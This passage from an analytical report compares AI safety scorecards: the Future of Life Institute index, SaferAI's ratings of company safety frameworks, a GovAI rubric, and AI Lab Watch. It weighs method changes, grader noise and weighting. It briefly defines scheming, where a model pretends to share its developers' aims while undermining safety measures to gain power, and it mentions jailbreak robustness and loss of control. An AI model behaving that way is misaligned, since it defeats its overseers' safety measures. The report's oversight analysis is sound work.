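| Information Sharing | +2.07 | +2.12 | +1.87 |
| **Overall score** | **+0.51** | **+0.78** | **+0.21** |
| Part from Governance and Information Sharing | +0.56 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
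| Part from the other four domains | −0.05 | +0.38 | +0.01 |

Governance and Information Sharing, both heavily rebuilt, account for about half of OpenAI's rise, nearly all of Google DeepMind's, and more than all of Anthropic's. The rest of the index lowered Anthropic's score on net.

This shows which domains the rise came from, but it does not prove that the changed methods caused it. The companies may have improved on the things that the new indicators cover. OpenAI, for example, declined to take part in the 2024 survey but gave detailed answers in 2025, which is a real change in its behaviour. Anthropic's real change could be anywhere from a slight decline, if none of the movement in the two rebuilt domains was real, to an improvement of 0.51, if all of it was.

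Some of the movement was almost certainly an artefact, because the panel gave credit in 2025 for things that were already true in 2024. When Anthropic's Governance grade rose from C+ to A-, panellists cited its status as a public benefit corporation and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to reduce the pull of short-term profit. The 2024 panel had already praised the care that Anthropic's founders put into its governance structure.

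xAI is an even clearer case. Its Governance score also rose by 1.28, but the two points in its favour, its corporate form and Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, both appear in the Future of Life Institute's first edition. The 2024 panel had counted that support under Transparency. It had also criticised xAI for having no internal board to review critical deployment decisions, but the institute dropped the internal-review indicator before the next edition.

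A penalty in the first edition may have exaggerated the rise further. In 2024 the institute deducted one "grade step" under Transparency and Communication from companies that did not engage with its survey, but it did not define a grade step. A step might be 0.3 points, roughly the gap between a B and a B-. It might instead be a whole point, because the institute described a bonus it considered for smaller companies as both a third of a grade step and a third of a point.

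The institute dropped the automatic penalty in July 2025 and made survey participation an ordinary indicator. Dropping the penalty would by itself add 0.17 to the overall score of a company that had lost a full point. OpenAI presumably received the penalty, since it had refused to take part. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only referred the institute to public documents, and it is unclear whether that counted as engagement. If they also lost a full point, the end of the penalty explains about a third of Anthropic's rise and most of Google DeepMind's.

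Changed methods could lower scores too. Zhipu's score for Risk Assessment fell from 1.55 to 0.35, although the index listed GLM-4 as its flagship model both times. The 2024 grading sheets cited a paper and the company's survey answers as evidence that Zhipu had tested GLM-4 for its ability to help with cyberattacks and to manipulate people. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute took its evidence on cyberattack tests from model cards, the documents that companies publish about individual models, and recorded no such tests for GLM-4. Since the 2024 sheets had already recorded one for the same model, the institute must have changed what it accepted as evidence or revised its view of that evidence.

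The institute also rebuilt the Safety Frameworks domain. Without it, the remaining three domains lowered Anthropic's overall score by 0.13 and Google DeepMind's by 0.11, and raised OpenAI's by 0.19. OpenAI's gain came almost entirely from Current Harms. In 2024, OpenAI's models were particularly easy to jailbreak (to get around their safeguards). The institute then replaced the two robustness tests it had used. Panellists did see some improvement in the models' robustness, so part of this gain is probably real.

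Meta's and xAI's gains in Safety Frameworks are stronger evidence of real change, because the choice of indicators can't explain why a company has a framework document it didn't have before. But these gains only show an existing practice spreading to more companies. The first rise in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores is weak evidence that they strengthened their commitments.

### Later changes in the domains that stayed the same

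A constant-item comparison requires a score for each indicator, but the panel grades only whole domains. (SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index score individual items, which makes the comparison easier.) The closest substitute is to compare only the domains where the institute did not change the list of indicators. Between July and December 2025, these were Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. Between December 2025 and July 2026, they were all the domains except Current Harms.

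The institute published only letter grades for each domain in 2026, but the numerical scores can be estimated. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 means its six domain scores add up to about 15.96. Its B- for Current Harms represents a score from 2.7 to just under 3.0, so the other five must average about 2.6, down from 2.72 in December 2025. The table gives the resulting ranges, allowing for rounding.

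| Company | July to Dec 2025, overall | Three unchanged domains | Dec 2025 to July 2026, overall | Five unchanged domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.03 | +0.47 | −0.01 | −0.06 to −0.14 |
| OpenAI | +0.21 | +0.56 | −0.03 | −0.08 to −0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | +0.32 | +0.74 | −0.07 | −0.05 to −0.13 |
| Meta | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.22 | +0.33 to +0.40 |
| xAI | −0.06 | +0.45 | −0.52 | −0.51 to −0.66 |

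Anthropic's overall score suggests that the company improved until July 2025 and then stopped. The domains whose methods changed less suggest nearly the opposite. Its scores for Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Existential Safety all fell in the first period, and its scores in all three domains with unchanged methods rose in the second. The later rise didn't show in the overall score because Anthropic lost points for Governance, after lobbying was moved out of that domain, and for Current Harms, after the company started training on users' conversations by default.

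However, grading can change even when the indicators stay the same. Google DeepMind's flagship was Gemini 2.5 Pro in both 2025 editions, and DeepSeek's was R1. Risk Assessment is supposed to cover the tests a company ran on its flagship, yet Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.88 and DeepSeek's by 1.00. Google DeepMind had answered the survey for the first time, so the panel may have learned more about its testing, but DeepSeek had not answered it.

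The Safety Frameworks domain provides a similar check. DeepSeek had no framework in either edition, but its score in that domain still rose from 0 to 0.55. Anthropic's score rose by 0.50 and OpenAI's by 0.55. Because these gains are no larger than DeepSeek's, they are weak evidence that either company's framework improved. Google DeepMind's rise of 0.95 is stronger evidence, particularly because its framework had clearly grown.

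xAI's score for Safety Frameworks did not change and Meta's rose by only 0.12, although both companies had formalised their frameworks in the meantime. This is evidence against the idea that the panel became more generous overall. The panel may have become more lenient only toward companies without a framework. Another possibility is that panellists relied less on SaferAI. In July 2025 the institute imported SaferAI's assessment of each framework, whereas in December it used SaferAI's indicators and left all the scoring to the panel.

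The small decline in 2026 does not come from the new indicators. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for Current Harms both rose, even though the new indicators cover military use and safety incidents, where one would expect the leading companies to lose points. Their scores fell in the domains that the institute did not change. Meta's improvement and xAI's sharp fall are at least as large in those domains as in the overall scores, so neither depends on the new indicators.

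### The rise and fall of the Chinese companies

In December 2025 the institute added its summaries of Chinese regulation, covering national and local law, voluntary standards and drafts. Z.ai's overall score rose by 0.50 in that edition and DeepSeek's by 0.65. Panellists gave the companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

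The summaries are an obvious explanation, but the July 2025 sheet on dangerous-capability tests already included a short note about China's mandatory security assessments. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, also joined the panel in December, and Z.ai gave the panel new information about how it worked with outside evaluators.

In July 2026 the summaries and Zeng were both still part of the index, but DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, Z.ai's by 0.24 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11. So the summaries do not guarantee higher grades. Either the companies' practices got worse, or panellists began using the same information differently.

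The written findings partly support the second explanation. The Future of Life Institute reports that the ratings of all three companies largely reflect Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". In December panellists had counted compliance with that regulation in the companies' favour, but by July they seem to have discounted it because it was mandatory.

Both approaches are defensible. Legally required practices belong in a measure of how safely a company acts, but not in a measure of its voluntary commitments, because complying with a law is little evidence of what the company would have done without it. But if a series switches from one approach to the other, changes in its scores cannot show whether Chinese companies' practices improved or deteriorated.

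### Grade boundaries

The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the 2026 edition gives OpenAI a downward arrow because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed the boundary at 2.3. xAI and DeepSeek have the same arrow for losses of more than half a point. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much as OpenAI but has no arrow, because its score stayed between 2.0 and 2.3.

A large rise in score can also produce only a small change in grade. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's score rose by 0.51 and Google DeepMind's by 0.21, yet each company moved up only one grade step, Anthropic from C to C+. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the 2026 edition gives a key with whole letters only, under which OpenAI would have had a C both times.

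F is the widest grade band, covering scores from 0 to just under 0.7. This matters most for Existential Safety, where a weak company could double its score from 0.3 to 0.6 and still receive an F. At least half of the companies have scored in that range in every edition, so repeated Fs do not rule out some movement. However, the available scores do not suggest much movement. xAI's scores in the first three editions were 0.35, 0.23 and 0.40, and Meta's were 0.17, 0.33 and 0.33.

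### How much could be chance

Even with a fixed method, scores would vary because panellists disagree and different people grade each edition. Individual grades are confidential, so only a hypothetical figure can illustrate the size of this variation. A plausible one is a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two grade steps, among the grades for one company in one domain.

With four graders, the standard error of the domain score (its typical distance from what a very large panel would have given) is 0.7 divided by the square root of 4, or 0.35. Averaging six domains reduces this to 0.14 if the errors are independent. The difference between two such editions then has a standard error of 0.20. On these assumptions, the leaders' losses of 0.01 to 0.07 in 2026 are indistinguishable from no change, and Meta's gain of 0.22 could easily be chance. The losses of more than 0.5 at xAI and DeepSeek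 are probably too large to be chance.

The July 2025 edition may have been noisier than the others because fewer people graded each domain. At least four panellists graded every domain in 2024, and the institute required at least three in December 2025, but it gave no minimum for July 2025. Each of that edition's seven scores for Information Sharing (3.7, 3.0, 3.0, 2.3, 1.0, 1.0 and 0) equals the value of a single letter grade, as would happen if only one person had graded the domain or if several had agreed exactly on every company. The decimals for Existential Safety are consistent with three graders, and those for the other four domains with two.

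This is an inference from rounded numbers, and the institute could easily correct it. If it is right, Anthropic's gain of 2.07 in Information Sharing, the largest single contribution to the first rise, may depend on one grader's opinion in July 2025. With so few graders, the same assumed spread gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the change since 2024. Google DeepMind's rise of 0.21 would then be smaller than the standard error, Anthropic's would be about twice the standard error, and OpenAI's about three times.

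Assuming that grades are independent probably also understates the error, because a strict grader is likely to be strict in every domain. If half of the variance comes from this general strictness, and the same four people grade all six domains, the standard error of an overall score nearly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.27. The change in score between two editions would then have a standard error of 0.38 if four different people graded the second, but only 0.14 if the same four returned, because their strictness would cancel out. Keeping the same graders may therefore reduce the error in measured change more than adding graders would.

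### Which comparisons deserve the most trust

The best comparison is between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. The institute kept all its indicators, added two in one domain, and retained six of the eight panellists. It claims in the 2026 edition to keep the indicators "largely stable across iterations", which is fair for these two editions. The main drawbacks are the lack of numerical domain scores and the new references to American state laws.

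Overall scores are a poor guide to how safety practices changed between July and December 2025. Three domains kept the same indicators and every earlier panellist returned, but the July grading may have been sparse, lobbying moved to a different domain, and the regulatory summaries were new. The increases in Risk Assessment are worth more attention, at least where the panel could point to better experiments.

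The change in scores from December 2024 to July 2025 is the least reliable, because the index dropped more than half of its original indicators and the survey penalty between those editions. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall improvement came in that period. Between the two most comparable editions, the leading companies' overall scores barely changed.

The institute could settle much of this with data it already has, by publishing the combined grades of Maharaj, Revanur, Russell and Krueger for each domain without revealing who gave which grade. If those four also thought that Anthropic had improved greatly by July 2025, a change of panel could not be the reason. They may not all have graded the same domains, so the institute would need to compare only the domains that each person graded more than once.

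That would not show whether the four had changed their own standards, or correct for the new indicators. The institute could test for both by asking current panellists to regrade the old evidence using today's indicators. It has published its grading sheets, but staff would have to fill some gaps, such as which companies already disclosed their system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) in November 2024. If the panellists gave Anthropic about 2.6 for 2024, the apparent rise would have come from the method, whereas a score near 2.1 would mean that most of the rise was real.

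Regrading three companies in two domains would be enough to test the most doubtful part of the rise, and would take much less work than a new edition, in which the panel grades nine companies in six domains.

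## SaferAI's scoring of published safety frameworks

SaferAI scores companies on 65 criteria, so its ratings can be compared item by item, unlike those of the AI Safety Index. The leading companies' totals hardly changed in the second half of 2025, but many of their scores on individual criteria did, including scores for companies that had not changed the text of their frameworks.

### From policy wording to a percentage

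SaferAI draws its criteria from its earlier proposal for managing AI risk and groups them into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company classifies known dangers, looks for unknown ones, and works out step by step how a model could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds meant to keep risk within that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and whether anyone monitors them. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can object to them, and who provides oversight.

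A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually a model's result on a capability test. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that a safeguard works, such as how rarely people manage to jailbreak the model. SaferAI wants frameworks to pair the two indicators, so that a model that reaches a given capability level must have safeguards of a given strength.

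SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that any capability threshold implies a risk tolerance, even if the company never states one. One person might think a company's safeguards are too weak because an attack could kill more than a million people, while another puts the chance of that at 5% and considers it acceptable. Testing the model would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept. SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent. The first probability estimates there were poor, but they gave outsiders something specific to criticise and improve.

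For each criterion, the scorers choose 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, and 50% if it covers the subject in reasonable detail but with important gaps. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". For SaferAI's December 2025 paper on twelve frameworks, one researcher did the initial scoring on three dimensions and another did it on governance. Two more researchers then checked the scores across companies.

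One criterion is whether a company describes, at least in words, the most harm it would accept in each area of risk. Meta's framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. Google DeepMind's uses the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. In July 2025 Meta received 90% for this criterion and Google DeepMind 10%, according to scores reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

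Two companion criteria ask for the tolerance in numbers, and Meta scored 0% on both. The three have equal weight:

(90 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 30

Meta also scored 0% for the process by which it chose its tolerance, which makes up a fifth of this part of the rating. That reduces the 30 to 24. Risk tolerance then counts for 35% of the dimension, and the thresholds, on which Meta scored 43, for the other 65%:

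0.35 × 24 + 0.65 × 43 = 36

A quarter of this score, or 9 points, counted toward Meta's total of 22. The criterion carries about 2.3% of the total weight, so if Meta had been as vague as Google DeepMind about the harm it would accept, its total would have been about two points lower.

### Why two of the leaders scored lower in July 2025

In the first round, in October 2024, SaferAI graded six companies from 0 to 5 on three dimensions, which did not include governance. Chow reported that Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak". xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about managing risk. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, hoped the company would publish something within six months.

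For its second round, in July 2025, SaferAI switched to percentage scores and changed the number of companies to twelve. It rated all of them "weak" or "very weak", as the Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter. The table gives the 2024 scores as percentages where a figure is available. Google DeepMind's 2024 score is approximate and comes from Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which put it at twice Meta's.

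| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

SaferAI told TIME that its method had become more detailed, which explained some of the fall in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores. Campos also pointed to the companies' conduct. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to have defences against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. He said Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments. In these comments, neither SaferAI nor Campos said how much each cause contributed.

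The new governance dimension did not cause Anthropic's fall. Anthropic scored 48% on it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). Without that dimension, Anthropic's July total would have been about 31%, a drop of around 13 points instead of 9. Google DeepMind scored 16% for governance, but leaving that dimension out would have raised its total by only one point.

The insider-threat change can't explain much of Anthropic's fall either. It belongs under risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total, so Anthropic would have had to lose 36 points in that dimension for its total to drop by 9. Its July score for treatment works out to about 38%, so it would have had to start at around 74%. In the later paper, SaferAI calculated that a framework combining the best feature of every company's framework would reach only 54% for treatment.

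A more likely cause is the change in what SaferAI read. In 2024 its researchers drew on every public document, including research papers and the system cards that accompany new models, but in later rounds they scored only the frameworks. This change most lowers the scores of companies that publish a lot outside their frameworks. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming, a search for dangers that nobody has yet listed, in a 2022 research paper. Its framework doesn't commit to the practice, and in July 2025 Anthropic scored 0% for identifying unknown risks, a criterion worth 5% of the total score.

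OpenAI's result complicates this explanation. OpenAI also publishes a lot of research, but its score must have risen by at least a few points, because it started below Google DeepMind's approximate 28% and reached 33%. So narrowing the evidence did not lower every leading company's score. OpenAI issued a new version of its framework in April 2025, and its clear account of who reviews decisions earned credit under governance.

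Anthropic also updated its policy later in October 2024, after SaferAI had published the first ratings, and revised it at least once more before the July 2025 round. Comparing only the criteria used in both rounds cannot separate the effect of those revisions from the effect of the new method. Governance had no scores in 2024, and SaferAI would have scored even an identically worded criterion from a different set of documents. The change of method probably accounts for most of Anthropic's decline and an unknown share of Google DeepMind's.

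The increases among the lowest-rated companies are easier to interpret, because xAI and Meta had both published frameworks since the first round. "Initially, [the companies] weren't even writing down their plans," Campos told Semafor.

### What the twelve frameworks promise

SaferAI's scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Knowing what the scorers look for is an advantage, even if they scored the framework fairly.

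The scores are low, but SaferAI describes its criteria as an aspirational benchmark, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. To see what is achievable now, it combined the best score that any company had earned on each criterion. A framework with all of these scores would get 51%, nearly three times the median.

The gap between the median and this ceiling is much wider for governance (20% and 75%) than for risk analysis (17% and 28%). Several companies' frameworks describe no risk committee, risk officer or internal audit, although banks and airlines have long had these. SaferAI suggests that companies are failing to adopt known methods in governance, but that the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. The second explanation seems plausible for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but less so for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable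 risk, on which almost every company scored 0%.

Nearly all the companies share other gaps. No company scored above 10% for looking for categories of risk it hasn't already named. None commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none gives a proper numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model is 6%.

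The best wording often comes from smaller developers. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42, for example, promises an annual external audit of its compliance, and Naver promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. The larger companies could copy these promises. But such promises may be easier to keep for a company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold, and an easy promise counts for less by the standard of depth.

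### Marking the same documents twice

SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed so it can track each company over time. While SaferAI was preparing the paper, xAI issued a new framework in August 2025 and Google DeepMind issued one in September. SaferAI rescored the affected criteria and reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not change their frameworks in this period, so any change in their scores must come from how SaferAI scored them.

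The next table compares the July scores, including those in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), with the paper's scores. Each cell lists the July score first.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28%, 26% | 26%, 21% | 48%, 49% | 35%, 34% |
| OpenAI | 27%, 32% | 34%, 28% | 38%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Meta | 33%, 23% | 36%, 27% | 15%, 15% | 22%, 21% |
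| Google DeepMind | 17%, 22% | 31%, 21% | 16%, 11% | 20%, 20% |
| xAI | 5%, 22% | 31%, 21% | 23%, 16% | 18%, 16% |

Meta's framework did not change, but its scores fell by about ten points in each of two dimensions. Its total fell by only one point, so its score for risk treatment must have risen. That score is 20% in the paper. It was about 4% that July, give or take a few points for rounding, if the institute's sheets match the ratings SaferAI published then.

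Scores on individual criteria changed even more. The table below shows some of them for the three companies whose frameworks stayed the same, again with July first.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds described in words | 90%, 50% | 90%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Standards for misuse safeguards described in words | 75%, 50% | 90%, 75% | 25%, 10% |
| Policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50%, 50% | 25%, 50% | 90%, 50% |
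| Use of external auditors | 75%, 75% | 75%, 50% | 10%, 10% |
| Executive risk officer | 75%, 75% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The scorers had become stricter about thresholds and safeguards. They agreed with their earlier judgements more often on governance, where the question is usually whether a post or committee exists. Scores for commitments to pause moved in both directions. Meta's fell by 40 points and OpenAI's doubled, leaving both at 50%, the same as Anthropic. xAI's rose from 10% to 50%, although it promises only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Whether pause commitments appear to have become stronger in 2025 therefore depends on the company, and the changes for Meta and OpenAI came entirely from the marking.

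Three companies left their frameworks unchanged, so they can serve as a rough control group for the two that revised theirs, Google DeepMind and xAI. In risk analysis, the three lost an average of about 7 points, while Google DeepMind and xAI each lost 10, so most of that fall reflects stricter scoring. In governance, the three lost less than a point on average, while Google DeepMind lost 5 and xAI lost 7. This is better evidence that the revised text is weaker, and it fits the revisions that SaferAI describes. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its oversight councils with a general reference to an "appropriate governance function", and xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

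Risk identification scores, by contrast, rose for both companies, by 5 points for Google DeepMind and 17 for xAI, while the companies with unchanged frameworks lost an average of 2. xAI's framework sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological weapon, which SaferAI considers the best published example of its kind. The revised frameworks seem to explain the dangers better while committing the companies to less. This conclusion is tentative because only three companies serve as controls, and the score of one of them changed by ten points.

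The total scores don't reflect any of this. SaferAI lists five ways in which Google DeepMind's new framework is weaker than the previous one, yet the company scored 20% both times. xAI's two-point fall is barely larger than the one-point changes at Anthropic and Meta, which came only from SaferAI's own marking.

Differences of one or two points between companies or rounds are too small to rely on, partly because SaferAI's figures contain errors and inconsistencies. By the weights in the July sheets, xAI should have received 56% for its risk indicators instead of 33%, and Google DeepMind 30% for covering known risks instead of 18%. Each correction would add about a point to the company's total. The paper, which SaferAI revised in 2026, also still gives conflicting figures in places. OpenAI's governance score is 35% in one passage and 39% in another, and the best-of-everything framework scores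 54% in the abstract but 51% in the results.

The weights also limit how well a total measures binding promises. Under the July weights, the policy on halting development counts for 3.25% of the total, external auditors for 2.5% and numerical capability thresholds for about 2.2%, so a company that abandoned all three would lose at most 8 points.

In the most prominent retreat so far, Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment in version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026. The paper mentions the change but scores the May 2025 version. If Anthropic's score for pausing fell from 50% to 0%, its total would drop by only 1.6 points, and a few better-written paragraphs elsewhere in the policy could offset that. The individual criteria and the quotations SaferAI publishes with them are therefore better evidence than the totals of whether commitments have weakened.

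### Whether text is the right thing to score

Companies object that a framework is only a small part of their safety work. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company's approach "extends well beyond what's captured" in the ratings. Campos's remark about Google DeepMind's good research partly supports this objection. A company that tests its models thoroughly but commits to little in writing will score below one that tests less but commits to more.

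SaferAI accepts that this can happen but gives several reasons for scoring only the frameworks. A framework is a formal commitment to continue doing something, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated. Counting every publication would favour the companies that publish most. System cards vary so much, even between models from the same company, that they are hard to score consistently. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has dropped a good practice that it never documented, and SaferAI says it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly so that regulators, investors and the public can hold companies to them.

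Scoring the text can also overrate a company, because a promise earns credit even if the company breaks it. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Publishing the scores may even encourage companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation. SaferAI says that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is more or less careful than its framework suggests.

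The objection is strong when the ratings are used to judge how safe a company is, and headlines about "risk management" encourage readers to use them that way. It is much weaker when the question is whether voluntary commitments have become more demanding. An unwritten practice may protect people, but the company can stop it at any time without breaking its word.

Another weakness is that SaferAI mostly checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. SaferAI acknowledges that a company could score well for setting capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find anything. The scorers do sometimes judge substance. They marked down Meta's promise to stop development partly because it covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so it might not apply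 if a competitor had an equally dangerous model. But they have no general way to mark down a clear, detailed commitment for being undemanding.

Legal liability could also lower a company's score. Fines like California's give its lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in its framework, and the score would then fall even if its engineers worked exactly as before. SaferAI recognises that detailed promises create legal exposure, but regards this as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. By the standard of depth, the lower score would be right, because the company would have committed to less.

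SaferAI has interests of its own. Its main funders in 2024 were the non-profit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Chow, and it promotes the approach to risk management that its criteria reward. Readers who doubt that anyone can usefully quantify the risk of an AI catastrophe will think that SaferAI penalises companies for not making up a number. Because SaferAI publishes its reasoning, these readers can leave out the criteria that reward quantification and recalculate the scores, which nobody can do with the AI Safety Index.

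### The GovAI rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes another way to judge the same documents. The rubric has seven criteria with 21 indicators, and its grades run from A for a gold standard to F for a substandard framework. The researchers offered it for others to use and did not grade any companies.

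"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" has broader criteria than SaferAI's. Graders judge whether a framework would keep risks at an acceptable level if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could confirm that it had. The first criterion addresses the weakness in SaferAI's method, since a grader could give a poor mark to a precisely worded threshold that is set too high. The second includes whether the commitments are realistic and whether the people responsible have enough authority and resources.

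Such questions call for much more judgement than a checklist, and two experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is could give the same framework very different grades. Alaga and colleagues suggest collecting grades through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read one another's reasoning, and then grade again. This would show how much the experts disagree, but a new panel two years later might have different standards, as with the AI Safety Index. An auditor with access to a company's internal records could go further than SaferAI or a panel and check whether the company does what its framework describes.

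SaferAI's checklist is better suited to tracking changes in wording, provided that the same scorers mark the old and new versions together. They could do this now with Anthropic's policies of May 2025 and February 2026. This would remove most of the drift that moved Meta's score for pausing by 40 points. The GovAI questions could then help to judge whether the new wording requires more or less of the company.

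## AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by one analyst

Zach Stein-Perlman graded companies alone, so AI Lab Watch had none of the turnover in graders that complicates the AI Safety Index. It is still a poor record of change because he discarded his first scorecard in 2025 and stopped maintaining the second that September. The project is more useful for its technical criticism of how companies test their models.

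### An unfunded project

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me" (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*, 2024). He had listed actions that frontier developers could take to improve safety, then used public information to judge how far each company had taken them.

Part of his original aim was to get public attention, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to get it. He launched anyway, largely for feedback that would help him decide whether to continue, and asked for help finding an institution to host the project. He expected someone else to soon produce a scorecard better suited to the public, backed by a credible organisation and graded by recognised experts. The Future of Life Institute published its first index that December.

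In 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he had redone the content from scratch.

### From actions to percentages

The new scorecard has seven categories, each with several criteria. Stein-Perlman scored every company on every criterion. He weighted the criteria and the categories by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much he could learn about them from his evidence. The table shows the results on AI Lab Watch as of 13 July 2025.

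| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
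| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures in order to gain power. Anthropic's total, with the categories in the order of the table, works out as follows:

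0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.5

xAI's 1% for risk assessment is the easiest score to trace back to evidence. Companies earned credit in this category for testing whether their models had dangerous capabilities, and for preparing to check how models would behave when the stakes are high. In the spring of 2025 Stein-Perlman found that xAI ran no tests for dangerous capabilities at all and had only said that it planned to.

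To do well on security, a company had to be preparing to protect its model weights and code from the most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, the fifth meant to withstand the most capable states. Stein-Perlman found that companies' published policies involve only level 3 or 4 for powerful AI, according to Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*. Google DeepMind's framework recommended level 4 at most, and the company scored 5%. Anthropic said it would eventually protect its weights from states but gave no details, and it scored 3%. OpenAI did not specify which attackers its standard was meant to stop, and it scored 0%.

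Stein-Perlman did not think companies needed level 5 yet, but he objected that nobody was planning to build it even though it would probably take at least a couple of years. He also thought that a company adopting it alone would fall behind its competitors, so strong security would require coordination. This is consistent with the treaty argument about deep commitments.

The planning category rated companies' preparation for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and are hard to make safe. Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic scored 14%, and OpenAI and DeepSeek both scored 0%.

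Four of the seven categories (planning, security, scheming and misuse) concern preparation for models more dangerous than those of the time, and together carry 51% of the weight. Of those 51 points, Google DeepMind earned about 4.3, Anthropic 3.3 and OpenAI 1.0. The three companies earned most of their points by testing current models and publishing safety research. Anthropic's overall lead came entirely from the other three categories.

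### Why the two scorecards do not form a series

Anthropic scored 48% on the old scorecard in 2024 and 27% on the new one in July 2025, but most of the categories had changed in between. The old categories were deployment, risk assessment, training, scalable alignment (supervising models that may outperform their supervisors), security, internal governance, and the company's alignment research programme. The new version has no separate category for internal governance, a good part of which had been based on whistleblower policies and non-disparagement agreements.

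Risk assessment was the only category that kept its name, but Stein-Perlman had rewritten its content, so Microsoft's score of 1% both times does not show that nothing changed. His weights were also supposed to reflect what mattered "currently", so he could have changed them whenever his view of the risks changed, even without rebuilding the scorecard. That is sensible in a guide to the industry's current state, but it makes old totals hard to compare with new ones.

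Score changes within one version are more informative. Soon after the launch, Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48% after one of its employees sent him corrections. Two of his criteria covered ways for staff and outsiders to raise safety concerns, including anonymously. Anthropic had promised a policy for reporting non-compliance in its safety framework, and the employee told him that the company had recently formalised one that met both criteria.

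Part of that rise therefore reflects something Anthropic had done. But the employee also clarified existing policies, and no other company had sent substantive corrections by then. A company with an equally good internal policy but nobody willing to write to Stein-Perlman would not have gained points. The AI Safety Index has the same problem with its questionnaire.

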